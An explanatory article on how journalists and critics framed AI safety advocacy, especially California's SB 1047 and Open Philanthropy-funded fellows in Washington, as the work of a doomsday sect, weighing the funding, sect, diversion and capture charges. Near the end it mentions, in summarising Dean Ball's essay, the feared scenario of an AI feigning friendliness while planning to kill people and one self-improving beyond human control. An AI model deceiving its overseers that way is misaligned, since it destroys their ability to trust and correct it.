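# Coverage that casts AI safety policy as the agenda of a billionaire-backed doomsday sect: California's SB 1047 and the Washington fellows

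## The bill, its backers and the religious language used about them

Between 2023 and 2026, several American journalists, investors and officials described the push for AI safety rules as the agenda of a rich movement that expects the end of the world. The two main cases are Politico's October and December 2023 reporting on policy staff in Washington whose salaries came from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and the fight over California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have imposed safety requirements on companies training the most expensive AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

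The movement in question is effective altruism (EA), whose members use evidence and calculation to try to do the most good and give much attention to catastrophic risks. Many of them worry about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, and some think advanced AI may well cause it. People who think so are usually called "doomers", a mostly hostile label. Words like this make up a frame, a choice of language and emphasis that suggests how readers should understand and judge an issue.

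The religious language used about the bill's backers is very different from the language of the bill itself. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Adelstein, a defender of effective altruism (EA), had "brushed off accusations that EA has turned into a quasi-religious movement". Section 22603 of the final bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have required a developer to "conduct an annual review of the safety and security protocol". Such compliance work is familiar in any hazardous industry, but critics of the bill held that the movement's beliefs explained the clause.

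### The people and organisations

Open Philanthropy is the grant-maker through which Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, give away most of their fortune. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, so articles from the time of the bill use the older name. In the announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that the couple had given over $4 billion through it and that its work on AI safety began in 2015. The $4 billion includes grants for other causes, such as malaria vaccines and housing reform, so the amount spent on AI is smaller. Other donors have also begun to give through the organisation, contributing over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025.

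The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a nonprofit that trains people with technical knowledge, mostly of AI or biotechnology, and then pays them for a year or two while they work as Horizon fellows in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments or think tanks. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Open Philanthropy incubated the programme and gave almost $3 million for the 2022 fellows. Horizon's other supporters have included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told the Chronicle that it takes no policy positions and turns away donors who want to buy particular policy outcomes.

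Dan Hendrycks, who also advises Elon Musk's company xAI, runs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024), an article in Fortune, reported that Open Philanthropy funds the center. Its lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored SB 1047. In California, a sponsor is an outside organisation that formally backs a bill and works with its author to get it passed. The other sponsors were Encode Justice, a youth organisation that campaigns against harms from AI, and Economic Security California Action, an advocacy group that usually works on economic policy. The similarly named Center for AI Policy was a separate group in Washington that lobbied Congress for binding rules on the most advanced systems.

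The bill's author was State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and the startup incubator Y Combinator, whose chief executive is Garry Tan, opposed it. In its letter, a16z warned that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development", meaning work on models that anyone may download and modify. Kohler (2024) noted in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, that Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill. Anthropic, which the bill would also have regulated, gave it measured support after some late changes.

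### From introduction to veto

SB 1047 applied to "covered models", which initially meant models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, and costly adaptations of them. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, publish a redacted version of it, keep the ability to shut the models down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. They would also have had to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from weapons, cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage, and similarly serious harms.

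SB 1047 was introduced on 7 February 2024, according to FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Politico's first article had appeared about four months earlier, so the frame was in print before the bill was introduced, and it had developed in coverage of federal offices rather than the state capitol. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official analysis for a 2 April hearing, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), described a bill that required developers to adopt safeguards "to prevent critical harms". The full Senate passed it on 21 May, by 32 votes to 1 according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*.

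The Assembly then reworked it. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists amended versions of 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August. One of the summer changes widened the protection of whistleblowers, after a committee of the Assembly recommended it. The August versions went further, and the official digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) allow a comparison:

- Legislators dropped a planned state office, the Frontier Model Division, and left oversight largely to the Attorney General.
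- A plain statement of compliance replaced a certificate that developers would have signed under penalty of perjury.
- The ban on release had covered models with an unreasonable risk that they "can cause or enable" a critical harm; it now covered those with an unreasonable risk that they "will cause or materially enable" one.
- The first yearly audit moved forward from 2028 to 2026.

The first three changes eased the burden on companies, while the change to the audit date increased it. Anthropic had asked for the end of the Frontier Model Division. According to Kohler, some supporters complained that the amendments had watered the bill down. Jeffries, the head of a startup, told Goldman in July, before the August amendments, that he had read every version of the bill and thought its essence had stayed the same.

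The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the changes on 29 August. The bill reached Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it on 29 September. The legislature did not override the veto.

### Four charges

Hostile coverage of the bill and its backers combined several accusations that have little logical connection. Goldman's report of 15 July 2024, published while the bill was in the Assembly, includes all of them even though it is fairly balanced.

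In one paragraph, Goldman introduces Hendrycks as a supporter of the bill, says that Open Philanthropy funds his nonprofit, and describes Open Philanthropy by its ties to "the controversial Effective Altruism (EA) movement". This is the start of the *funding charge*, the claim that a few rich donors pay for the people and groups who advance the policy, with too little disclosure. Goldman did not allege that anyone had hidden the payment. Testing the charge requires grant records, payrolls and the disclosure rules that applied. Testing the further claim that the money changed the policy requires evidence of what the recipients would have done without it. Fortune reported in 2025 that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and at the time the White House's chief adviser on AI, claimed that "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy had reshaped the American debate. He cited a poll in which 83% of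 respondents in China, against 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweigh its harms. The poll cannot show that grants produced this difference, since Americans and Chinese differ in many other ways that affect how they see a new technology.

The next paragraph in Goldman's article quotes Tan's response to a list of EA-affiliated organisations that supported the bill, some of which had received money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn: "EA just doing EA things." The joke works only for readers who already find EA odd, and the article has by then used the word "doomers". This is a faint version of the *sect charge*, the claim that the people behind a policy hold an apocalyptic creed and behave like a cult or religious movement. Grant databases and the text of a bill don't contain evidence for that charge. It would have to come from what these people predict and how firmly,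 whether they change their minds when a prediction fails, and how they treat members who dissent or leave.

Goldman also spoke to Andrew Ng, a former head of Google Brain, who wanted rules against nonconsensual pornographic deepfakes, and to Jeffries, who would rather have talked about voice-cloning scams. Both remarks reflect the *diversion charge*, that talk of future catastrophe distracts lawmakers from harms AI does now. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, made the charge directly when she criticized the bill for its focus on "hypothetical rather than demonstrable risks". Wiener told Goldman that other bills on deepfakes and algorithmic discrimination were moving through the same legislature. "You can't do everything in one bill," he said. The charge can therefore be checked, whatever anyone's beliefs, by finding out what became of those other bills and whether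 SB 1047 took time or votes from them.

The final charge is *capture*, that the proposed rules would protect leading AI companies tied to the donors. Goldman reported the worry that regulation would end up serving "a select few AI model developers", and named OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta, but did not report a tie to the donors. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported one, Open Philanthropy's 2017 commitment of $30 million to OpenAI. But OpenAI later opposed SB 1047, so a tie alone is not enough to support the charge. Supporting it would also require showing which companies would have gained from the rules and what those companies did about them.

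Only the sect charge is religious; a critic could make the other three against a dairy lobby. It is still reasonable to cover them together, because someone who writes about a lobby should say what it wants and why, and if donors pay for AI policy because they fear extinction, their fear is part of the story. But coverage goes wrong when it treats proof of one charge as proof of the rest. Records show that Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety, for example, but they don't show whether anyone there behaves like a member of a cult.

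### Whose words

The religious language varies with the kind of writing. A social media post such as Tan's can insinuate in five words without making an argument. An opinion piece can argue openly that a movement is a religion, and readers can weigh the argument. Opinion pieces don't have to use religious language, though. Kohler's commentary, a signed piece of analysis, sorts the parties to the dispute by their arguments and doesn't use cult vocabulary for any of them. By convention, news reporters keep their own judgment out of their reports, so readers may take a loaded word there as plain description.

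Even within a news report, it matters who is speaking. Fortune attributed the phrase "propaganda money" to Sacks. The source of the "accusations" that Adelstein brushed off is less clear, because the sentence names no accuser and "quasi-religious" appears in the reporter's paraphrase. Goldman put "doomers" in quotation marks without attributing it to anyone, and explained it as "pessimists pushing for guardrails". She treated "accelerationists", the label for the other side, the same way. She also wrote that the picture of two warring gangs, a comparison Wiener himself had made, hid the seriousness of the issues. Her use of the word "doomers" therefore doesn't make her article hostile coverage.

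Wording is hardest to attribute when a reporter summarises other people. In an April report on safety groups that recruit online video makers, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the species and think that "the doomsday forecasts" overestimate existing technology. The judgment is the experts', but the sentence doesn't make clear whether "doomsday" is their word or the reporter's. The Markup used plainer language for much the same belief in AI's danger. It wrote that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who supported SB 1047, "believes that advanced AI could contribute to the extinction of humanity", and it did not label him.

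## Politico's reporting on Open Philanthropy's fellows and lobbyists in Washington

Between October 2023 and February 2024, Brendan Bordelon, who covers the technology industry's lobbying for Politico, wrote five articles about who was paying for AI policy work in Washington. Four dealt with Open Philanthropy, its grantees and the effective altruists around it. The other dealt with Senate staff whose salaries came partly from Google, Microsoft and other companies, so readers can compare how he described the same arrangement under two sets of funders.

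### The fellows

Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* on 13 October 2023, while Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was gathering advice for a law on AI. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute, starting with nearly $3 million for its 2022 fellows. The three senators Schumer had picked to lead on AI, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed with Josh Hawley that companies should need a licence to work on advanced AI. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows were also working in the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments and for the House Science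 and Senate Commerce committees.

The offices' answers suggest that the fellows' work varied. Young's spokesperson said that his fellow worked on biosecurity and had "limited involvement in AI policymaking". An aide at Senate Commerce said that the fellow there had worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chipmaking, and had since joined the permanent staff. Heinrich's office said that senior aides supervised its fellow. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and Rounds's office did not reply. Bordelon wrote that fellows appeared to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills. His evidence was an Open Philanthropy web page that listed "drafting legislation" among a fellow's tasks, and photographs of two fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI. He did not identify any clause that a fellow wrote.

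Tim Stretton, of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, told Bordelon that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests, and should not draft laws or brief lawmakers where their backers could conceivably gain. He saw a conflict of interest in Open Philanthropy's financial and personal ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected that paying fellows through an intermediary, Horizon, suggested an attempt to mask the link to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI firms. He compared it to a pro-Israel lobby paying foreign-policy staff through an ostensibly independent foundation.

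Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, answered that Horizon's founders had started the programme as consultants to Open Philanthropy before they could set up their own legal entity. Even then, he said, Open Philanthropy took no active part in choosing the fellows, training them or deciding where they would work. He called the idea that profit motivated its funders or grantees "misguided". Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the programme was neutral on policy, as he also told The Chronicle of Philanthropy, and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Both men pointed out that other organisations pay for congressional fellows too, and the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits do so.

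These responses only partly answer Stretton's objection. Under his rule, it is enough that Open Philanthropy had a position on the subject and the fellow worked on it, whatever the funder intended. Skaggs's suspicion of concealment is weaker, since Horizon published its fellows' placements and biographies on its website, which Bordelon cited. The two organisations were less open about money. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on the fellows since the first grant, and Zwetsloot did not answer when asked what share of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy.

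Spokespeople for both organisations said that neither screened applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk, but Bordelon found a document that is hard to reconcile with that denial. In a Google document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy had written that the programme was open to applicants who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks" and in the long-term effects of technology. The document also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. By October 2023 this language no longer appeared on Horizon's page about the fellowship. Someone could honestly claim an interest in catastrophic risk without believing that catastrophe is likely. But people who choose to study a danger probably worry about it more than most, so a funder can attract a more worried group of applicants without asking anyone what they believe.

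Open Philanthropy spent much less on the fellows than on the think tanks. Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organisation, received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2023 for work on AI risks and $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants at his discretion. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Matheny had founded, received $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021, almost all of its funding. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said strict guidelines stopped any funder from influencing its analysis. CSET's spokesperson said the center had complete discretion over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasised present harms.

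The most concrete attempt to influence policy that the article describes came from RAND, one of these think tanks. In April 2023, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed proposal for AI licensing to members of the Omidyar Network, a set of policy groups founded by another technology billionaire. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and he asked the email's recipients to keep it off the public internet. Hiday confirmed the email and said Alstott wanted the proposal kept private because it was not yet final.

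### The same arrangement with industry money

In *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, published on 3 December, Bordelon (2023) described a second group of AI fellows in the Senate. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has been sending scientists to Congress for fifty years, had placed six there through a "rapid response" programme. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia paid about 35% of the cost. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised both its chief executive and OpenAI, had suggested the programme to the head of the AAAS over dinner in July and then asked friends in the industry for money. Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows, each took one of the new fellows.

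The defence was again that the funders had no say in who became a fellow or where the fellows went, as Open Philanthropy had argued in October. Stretton was still not persuaded, and asked how people would feel if Bank of America paid for staff who worked on the Banking Committee. To his credit, he objected to the arrangement whoever the funder was. The two sources of funding were also linked, because Horizon gave the AAAS $150,000 to help start its programme.

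Travis Moore, the founder of TechCongress, described a stricter practice. His organisation began with money from Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, but no longer takes corporate donations. It avoids fellowships that centre on one technology, and Moore said that an applicant who wants to work only on AI is "a red flag". By that standard, the AAAS programme looks no better than a Horizon placement in AI. Most of the people Bordelon interviewed blamed Congress for the demand for fellows. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and pays too little to keep specialists. Zwetsloot had told him in October that he hoped programmes like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary. In the meantime, company-sponsored briefings fill the gap, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*.

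### RAND and the executive order

On 16 December Bordelon wrote about RAND again, reporting in *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role in Biden's AI order* that its researchers had been "a driving force" behind the reporting requirements in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Those requirements obliged companies developing the most capable models to give the government information about the models' training and safety test results.

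RAND did not deny that it had helped. According to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), Hiday said that RAND exists to do research and share it with policymakers. The dispute was over how much RAND had done and who had initiated it. Liberty Nation, a right-wing site, repeated an AI researcher's comment to Politico that RAND would have been a "technical assistance operation" if it had only helped the White House carry out its own priorities, but was an "influence operation" because it had made the initial recommendations for key provisions. The distinction is a good one, though it rests on the judgment of a single unnamed researcher. According to CryptoRank's *RAND's role in shaping Biden's AI policy*, one of RAND's own employees worried at an internal meeting in October that the link with Open Philanthropy might damage the organisation's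 reputation for rigour.

### The words of 30 December

In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, on 30 December, Bordelon turned from the money to the people, whom he compared to members of a religion. In October he had written of an "AI apocalypse" and of Open Philanthropy's "apocalyptic focus", but a reader could take both phrases as descriptions of what the group feared.

| Word | How it appears | Whose voice |
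|---|---|---|
| "cult" | Effective altruism has "morphed into a cult", according to "some observers" | Reporter's paraphrase of unnamed people |
| "cult" | Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, uses the word for the movement | Quoted, from a named speaker |
| "religious converts" | Effective altruists arrive in Washington with a fervour like that of converts | Reporter |
| "prophets" | "The prophets of the AI apocalypse" enjoy an avalanche of tech dollars | Reporter |
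| "messianic" | Effective altruists hold an "almost messianic belief" in AI's apocalyptic potential | Reporter |

Of the religious terms in its reporting, Politico attributes only "cult" to a named speaker. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said that the San Francisco Bay Area was "very susceptible to cults", but his remark was about the region. The other religious terms are the reporter's own, although news writing conventionally attributes such language to a source.

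Connell's "tell" for recognising members was that they seem to go by three initials, like Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a large donor to the movement. Bordelon added reports of group houses and polyamorous relationships, and described effective altruists as young, usually white and often privileged. These details may show that they have a subculture, but they are weak evidence about whether its members can change their minds or leave. Two of the article's sources, the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Émile Torres, had left and were criticising the movement openly. The article's better evidence about dissent is that several biosecurity researchers asked for anonymity because they feared losing grants from funders linked to effective altruism. That fear is a real drawback of having one dominant funder in a small field, though scientists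 who depend on a single government agency may feel it too.

Bordelon also wrote that effective altruists had an "unshaking certainty that they alone can prevent human extinction". He quoted nobody who claimed this, and none of the young staffers he was describing. Earlier in the article, he had written that most were not so militant and that they differed in degree and in their timelines. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive and the most senior defender in the article, wrote that there was "genuine and important expert disagreement" about existential risk from AI and that his group had no wish to hide it. He argued that data about catastrophes that have not yet happened will always be limited, and recalled that critics had called Open Philanthropy's work on pandemics speculative before COVID.

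Samuel Hammond, an economist at the same think tank as Graves and an ally of the movement, objected to the wording of the question. He said that asking whether people "believe this stuff" sounded dismissive when the beliefs were that pandemics can be bad and that digital minds may become very powerful. Everyone accepts the first belief, but many researchers dispute the second. Still, his complaint about the wording is fair, because a forecast isn't necessarily a religious belief, even if it turns out to be wrong.

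Connell also said that her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed researchers to describe biological threats as catastrophic to secure future grants from Open Philanthropy. The center replied that its work on large-scale biological threats long predated its first grant, in 2016, and that Open Philanthropy had not funded it to work on existential risks. Emails and grant applications could settle the dispute.

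### The first registered lobbyists

Bordelon's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* (23 February 2024) reported that the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety had each registered their first lobbyists in late 2023 and spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of that year. They received money from Open Philanthropy and from Lightspeed Grants, a fund that Jaan Tallinn backs. The Center for AI Policy wanted to make developers liable for "severe harms", require permits for high-risk systems, and let regulators pause projects in an emergency. Critics saw the lobbying as a "smokescreen" that would raise barriers for smaller companies and draw attention away from job losses and discrimination. Nathan Calvin, of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, replied that the risks of AI remained neglected and that development could outpace the response.

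The sums were small by Washington's standards. Lazzaro (2023), in the Fortune newsletter *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, put the federal lobbying of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft at nearly $69 million in 2022, more than eighty times the two nonprofits' combined rate. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the companies' total covers taxes, antitrust and everything else they lobby on, while the nonprofits' figure leaves out the fellowships and the think-tank grants. Corporations and their trade groups also hired 85% of the lobbyists who took on AI issues in 2023, according to Public Citizen's *Corporate Lobbyists From Every Industry Swarm Washington to Influence AI Regulations*. Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, later wrote that the group could not get funding from its traditional donors and would have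 to close within 30 days unless it found more money.

### Two vocabularies

Bordelon was also critical of the technology companies. In the article about their fellows, he wrote that they were "channeling money through a venerable science nonprofit" and that the new programme was "covered with AI industry fingerprints". In another 2024 article, about the lobbyists whom IBM, Meta and their allies had sent to argue against strict safety rules, he described a "new influence web" with "wealthy new players". He had used the same image in October, when he called Open Philanthropy's network a "sprawling web". The complaint that he treated corporate lobbying as normal and philanthropy as sinister is therefore only partly right, because his language about money and access was suspicious of both. Other coverage was milder about the industry. A 2024 ABC News headline, "The AI industry uses a light lobbying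 touch to educate Congress", described a campaign that lawmakers and lobbyists said had succeeded in holding up legislation.

Bordelon describes the people in the two groups differently. He introduced the six industry-funded fellows by their credentials, noting that five had PhDs and two had worked for big technology firms. Nobody in that article speculates about what they believe, where they live or whom they date. When he writes about the effective altruists, he describes their housing, relationships, race and state of mind. In the headlines, the industry's staffers were "funded by tech giants", while the safety groups' lobbyists were "doomsayers funded by billionaires", which labels their beliefs as well as their funding.

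Some of this difference comes from the subject. A company's motive for lobbying on AI is obvious, whereas a donor who says he is trying to prevent extinction invites questions about why he thinks extinction is possible. It is therefore reasonable to report the belief and the grounds for it, as Bordelon often did. But words such as "prophets" and "messianic" add a judgment about the believer's mind that has no equivalent in Bordelon's reporting on the industry's fellows.

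### The diversion charge

The critics who spoke to Politico worried less about the network's resemblance to a religion than about lawmakers' limited time. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, called the network's concern with speculative harms "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". She feared that it would distract lawmakers from existing systems, which already inject bias, spread misinformation, weaken privacy and threaten copyright. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, thought this could happen because Congress gives a technology issue one burst of attention and then moves on. "And if you only have one shot," he asked, "what do you do?" He also asked how likely the predicted catastrophes were and on what basis anyone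 claimed to know.

Two Black members of Congress made the argument from the perspective of people already affected by AI. Senator Cory Booker said he was also concerned about existential dangers, but that most Americans did not realise AI was already screening résumés and choosing the ads on their phones. Representative Valerie Foushee, at a House hearing in October 2023, called the existential risks "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction" and said they should not come before concerns such as equity, bias, privacy and disinformation. Representative Ted Lieu, who had sponsored a bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons on its own, was milder. He thought the people warning him were sincere, but wondered why so few of them asked him to regulate facial recognition.

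The charge that talk of AI doomsday is a diversion and the comparison with religion had both appeared in the press before Politico combined them with the story about salaries in October 2023. That summer, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and a week later the *Washington Post* quoted critics who thought the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research". *Big bang, low bar*, an academic article on how the public weighs such risks, discusses both pieces.

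Hiday replied for RAND that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside AI's other effects. Hammond told Bordelon that people who accused the safety groups of distraction were "full of it", that donors had spent billions on "woke" politics, and that the argument over racial bias in face recognition was itself a "major distraction" built on cherry-picked examples. He offered no evidence that the examples were cherry-picked. At least one of the groups also worked on a present-day issue. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc* lists only one bill, the AI Labeling Act of 2023, a proposal to label AI-generated content, but does not show how much effort the group put into it.

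Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested one version of the charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Two other groups read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

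The headlines about extinction raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The rating of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

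One result in the second experiment went the other way. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though after correction this fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.051). The third experiment did not reproduce the effect, but it had no British participants, so it cannot rule out a real effect among the British half of the earlier sample. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that they had found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fair summary of the mixed results.

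The experiments are good evidence against the idea that a frightening story makes readers worry less about other things. They cannot show much about Congress, because Venkatasubramanian's argument concerns a legislature with limited time. A survey participant can rate both kinds of harm highly, but a committee that spends a morning on bioweapons cannot spend the same morning on hiring software. The participants also read five headlines on one occasion, whereas an anonymous researcher had told Bordelon that in Washington the effect came from repetition, from having the message "constantly in your face". Staff and money matter as well. Hanson said that technologists who disagreed had no funding or organisations with which to argue back. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI, likewise treats the Zurich result as evidence against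 distraction in individuals and leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. A test for Congress would have to compare hearings, bills and staff hours on present harms before and after the fellows arrived, or between offices that had a fellow and similar offices that did not.

### How others retold the story

Other outlets picked up the October article quickly. In her Fortune newsletter of 17 October, Lazzaro wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington", adding the word "covertly" herself. She did not name the Horizon Institute, and she left out effective altruism and all of Levine's and Zwetsloot's replies. She added the companies' lobbying totals and a paragraph on the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling. She presented Open Philanthropy as another Silicon Valley interest group and made the story about corporate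 power.

The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, presented the story as one about party politics. Its first sentence called the funder "left-wing", and it reported that Moskovitz and Tuna had given overwhelmingly to Democrats. It kept Levine's statement that Horizon was separate but left out Stretton's and Skaggs's ethical objections to the fellowship.

The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, in the magazine of the right-wing John Birch Society, kept Stretton's objection and Levine's reply. But it ended by accusing Open Philanthropy of a tactic from the "authoritarian playbook", the use of fear to justify government control. It also misreported Open Philanthropy's $5.2 million in funding for the Center for AI Safety as $5.2 billion. Raji had worried in Politico that experts funded by Open Philanthropy could help entrench the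 largest companies by pushing for licences, but The New American has her contending that Open Philanthropy wants licences *because* they would entrench companies in its network, a claim about motive that she had not made.

All three of these retellings left out effective altruism, although Politico had devoted several paragraphs to it. The accusation about funding could evidently spread without the accusation about a sect.

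In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny, citing Bordelon's articles on RAND and on the lobbyists and demanding details of RAND's part in the executive order (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI, though Bordelon, whom he cited for this, had written only of close ties to the industry. Cruz also argued that the order continued a campaign to censor Americans in the name of fighting misinformation. Raji had feared nearly the opposite, that the same donors would make Congress neglect misinformation.

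By 2025 the policy at issue had changed. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* put effective altruism back in the headline but was mainly about controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which many in the movement support. It reported that one fellow had worked in support of such controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and that Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, had introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. The article left out present harms such as bias and privacy, which had mattered so much to Raji and Venkatasubramanian.

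The Washington Examiner added that Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's foundations, had given Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, which partly fills the gap Levine left by calling the amount "in flux". It also reported that Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, which weakens the Daily Caller's portrayal of a left-wing operation. A person close to the institute said that the fellows held a wide range of views on effective altruism and that some were sceptical of it. But the article also reused Stretton's 2023 remark about the AI industry inserting its staffers into Congress without giving its date, as though he were commenting on the new findings.

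Another Washington Examiner article, *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026), extended the story back to 2021. Using records obtained under freedom-of-information law, the newspaper reported that Matheny, then at the White House, had brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET under the same 1970 law. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it. Buchanan, who became one of the architects of the chip controls, said that he had followed every ethics rule and had answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The reporter also cautioned, as most earlier retellings had not, that donors often support people who already agree with them, so a tie to a donor does not show that the donor dictated anyone's opinions.

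## The case that SB 1047 was the bill of a doomsday movement

Open Philanthropy's critics could name the people in Washington whose salaries it paid, but not a clause that any of them had written. SB 1047 gave the critics a better example, because one of the bill's sponsors had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy and had helped draft it. Dean Ball made their case most fully in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, an August 2024 essay in the online magazine Pirate Wires, published while the Assembly was considering the bill.

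### Dean Ball's argument

Ball wanted to explain why Wiener had not backed down. Hundreds of academics, most startup founders, the venture capital industry and the biggest technology companies opposed the bill, as did senior congressional Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi. Wiener hoped to represent San Francisco in Congress, so he had good reason to keep the technology industry on his side. Yet he kept calling the bill "light-touch" and its opponents merely the "loudest voices". Ball's two explanations were that effective altruists had long had influence over Wiener and that California's legislature saw itself as the technology regulator for the whole country.

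By Ball's account, the influence began with housing. Since at least 2018, Wiener has championed the YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") movement, which campaigns for more building. Open Philanthropy was the movement's first institutional funder. It had given the movement about $5 million by late 2023, including $500,000 to the nonprofit California YIMBY before that group sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills, which Newsom signed in 2021. Wiener and the effective altruists had therefore been working together for years before he took up AI.

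Ball writes that when ChatGPT alarmed politicians in late 2022, almost every group with an AI policy to offer was "led by doomers", and that legislators turned to these groups "if only because they were the only ones who showed up". Wiener turned to Hendrycks and the Center for AI Safety, which by then had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy. The center set up a lobbying arm and, according to Ball, drafted the bill "in all but name".

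Ball thinks the people Wiener consulted live in "a parallel universe". They have worried about AI for decades, and their arguments depend on a few "load-bearing ideas", such as an AI that pretends to be friendly while planning to kill people, or one that repeatedly improves itself until it far surpasses us. They have their own nonprofits and publications, and Ball calls the result an "echo chamber". He also suspects them of wanting power, since people who help write a law are well placed to get jobs enforcing it, and he mentions Hendrycks's stake in a safety start-up.

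He thinks these beliefs explain what was in the bill. Many effective altruists see open-source AI as a threat to all life on Earth, and Ball expected the bill's liability rules to make releasing powerful open models too risky for developers. Earlier in 2024, the center had proposed strict rules for models trained with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the bill's threshold.

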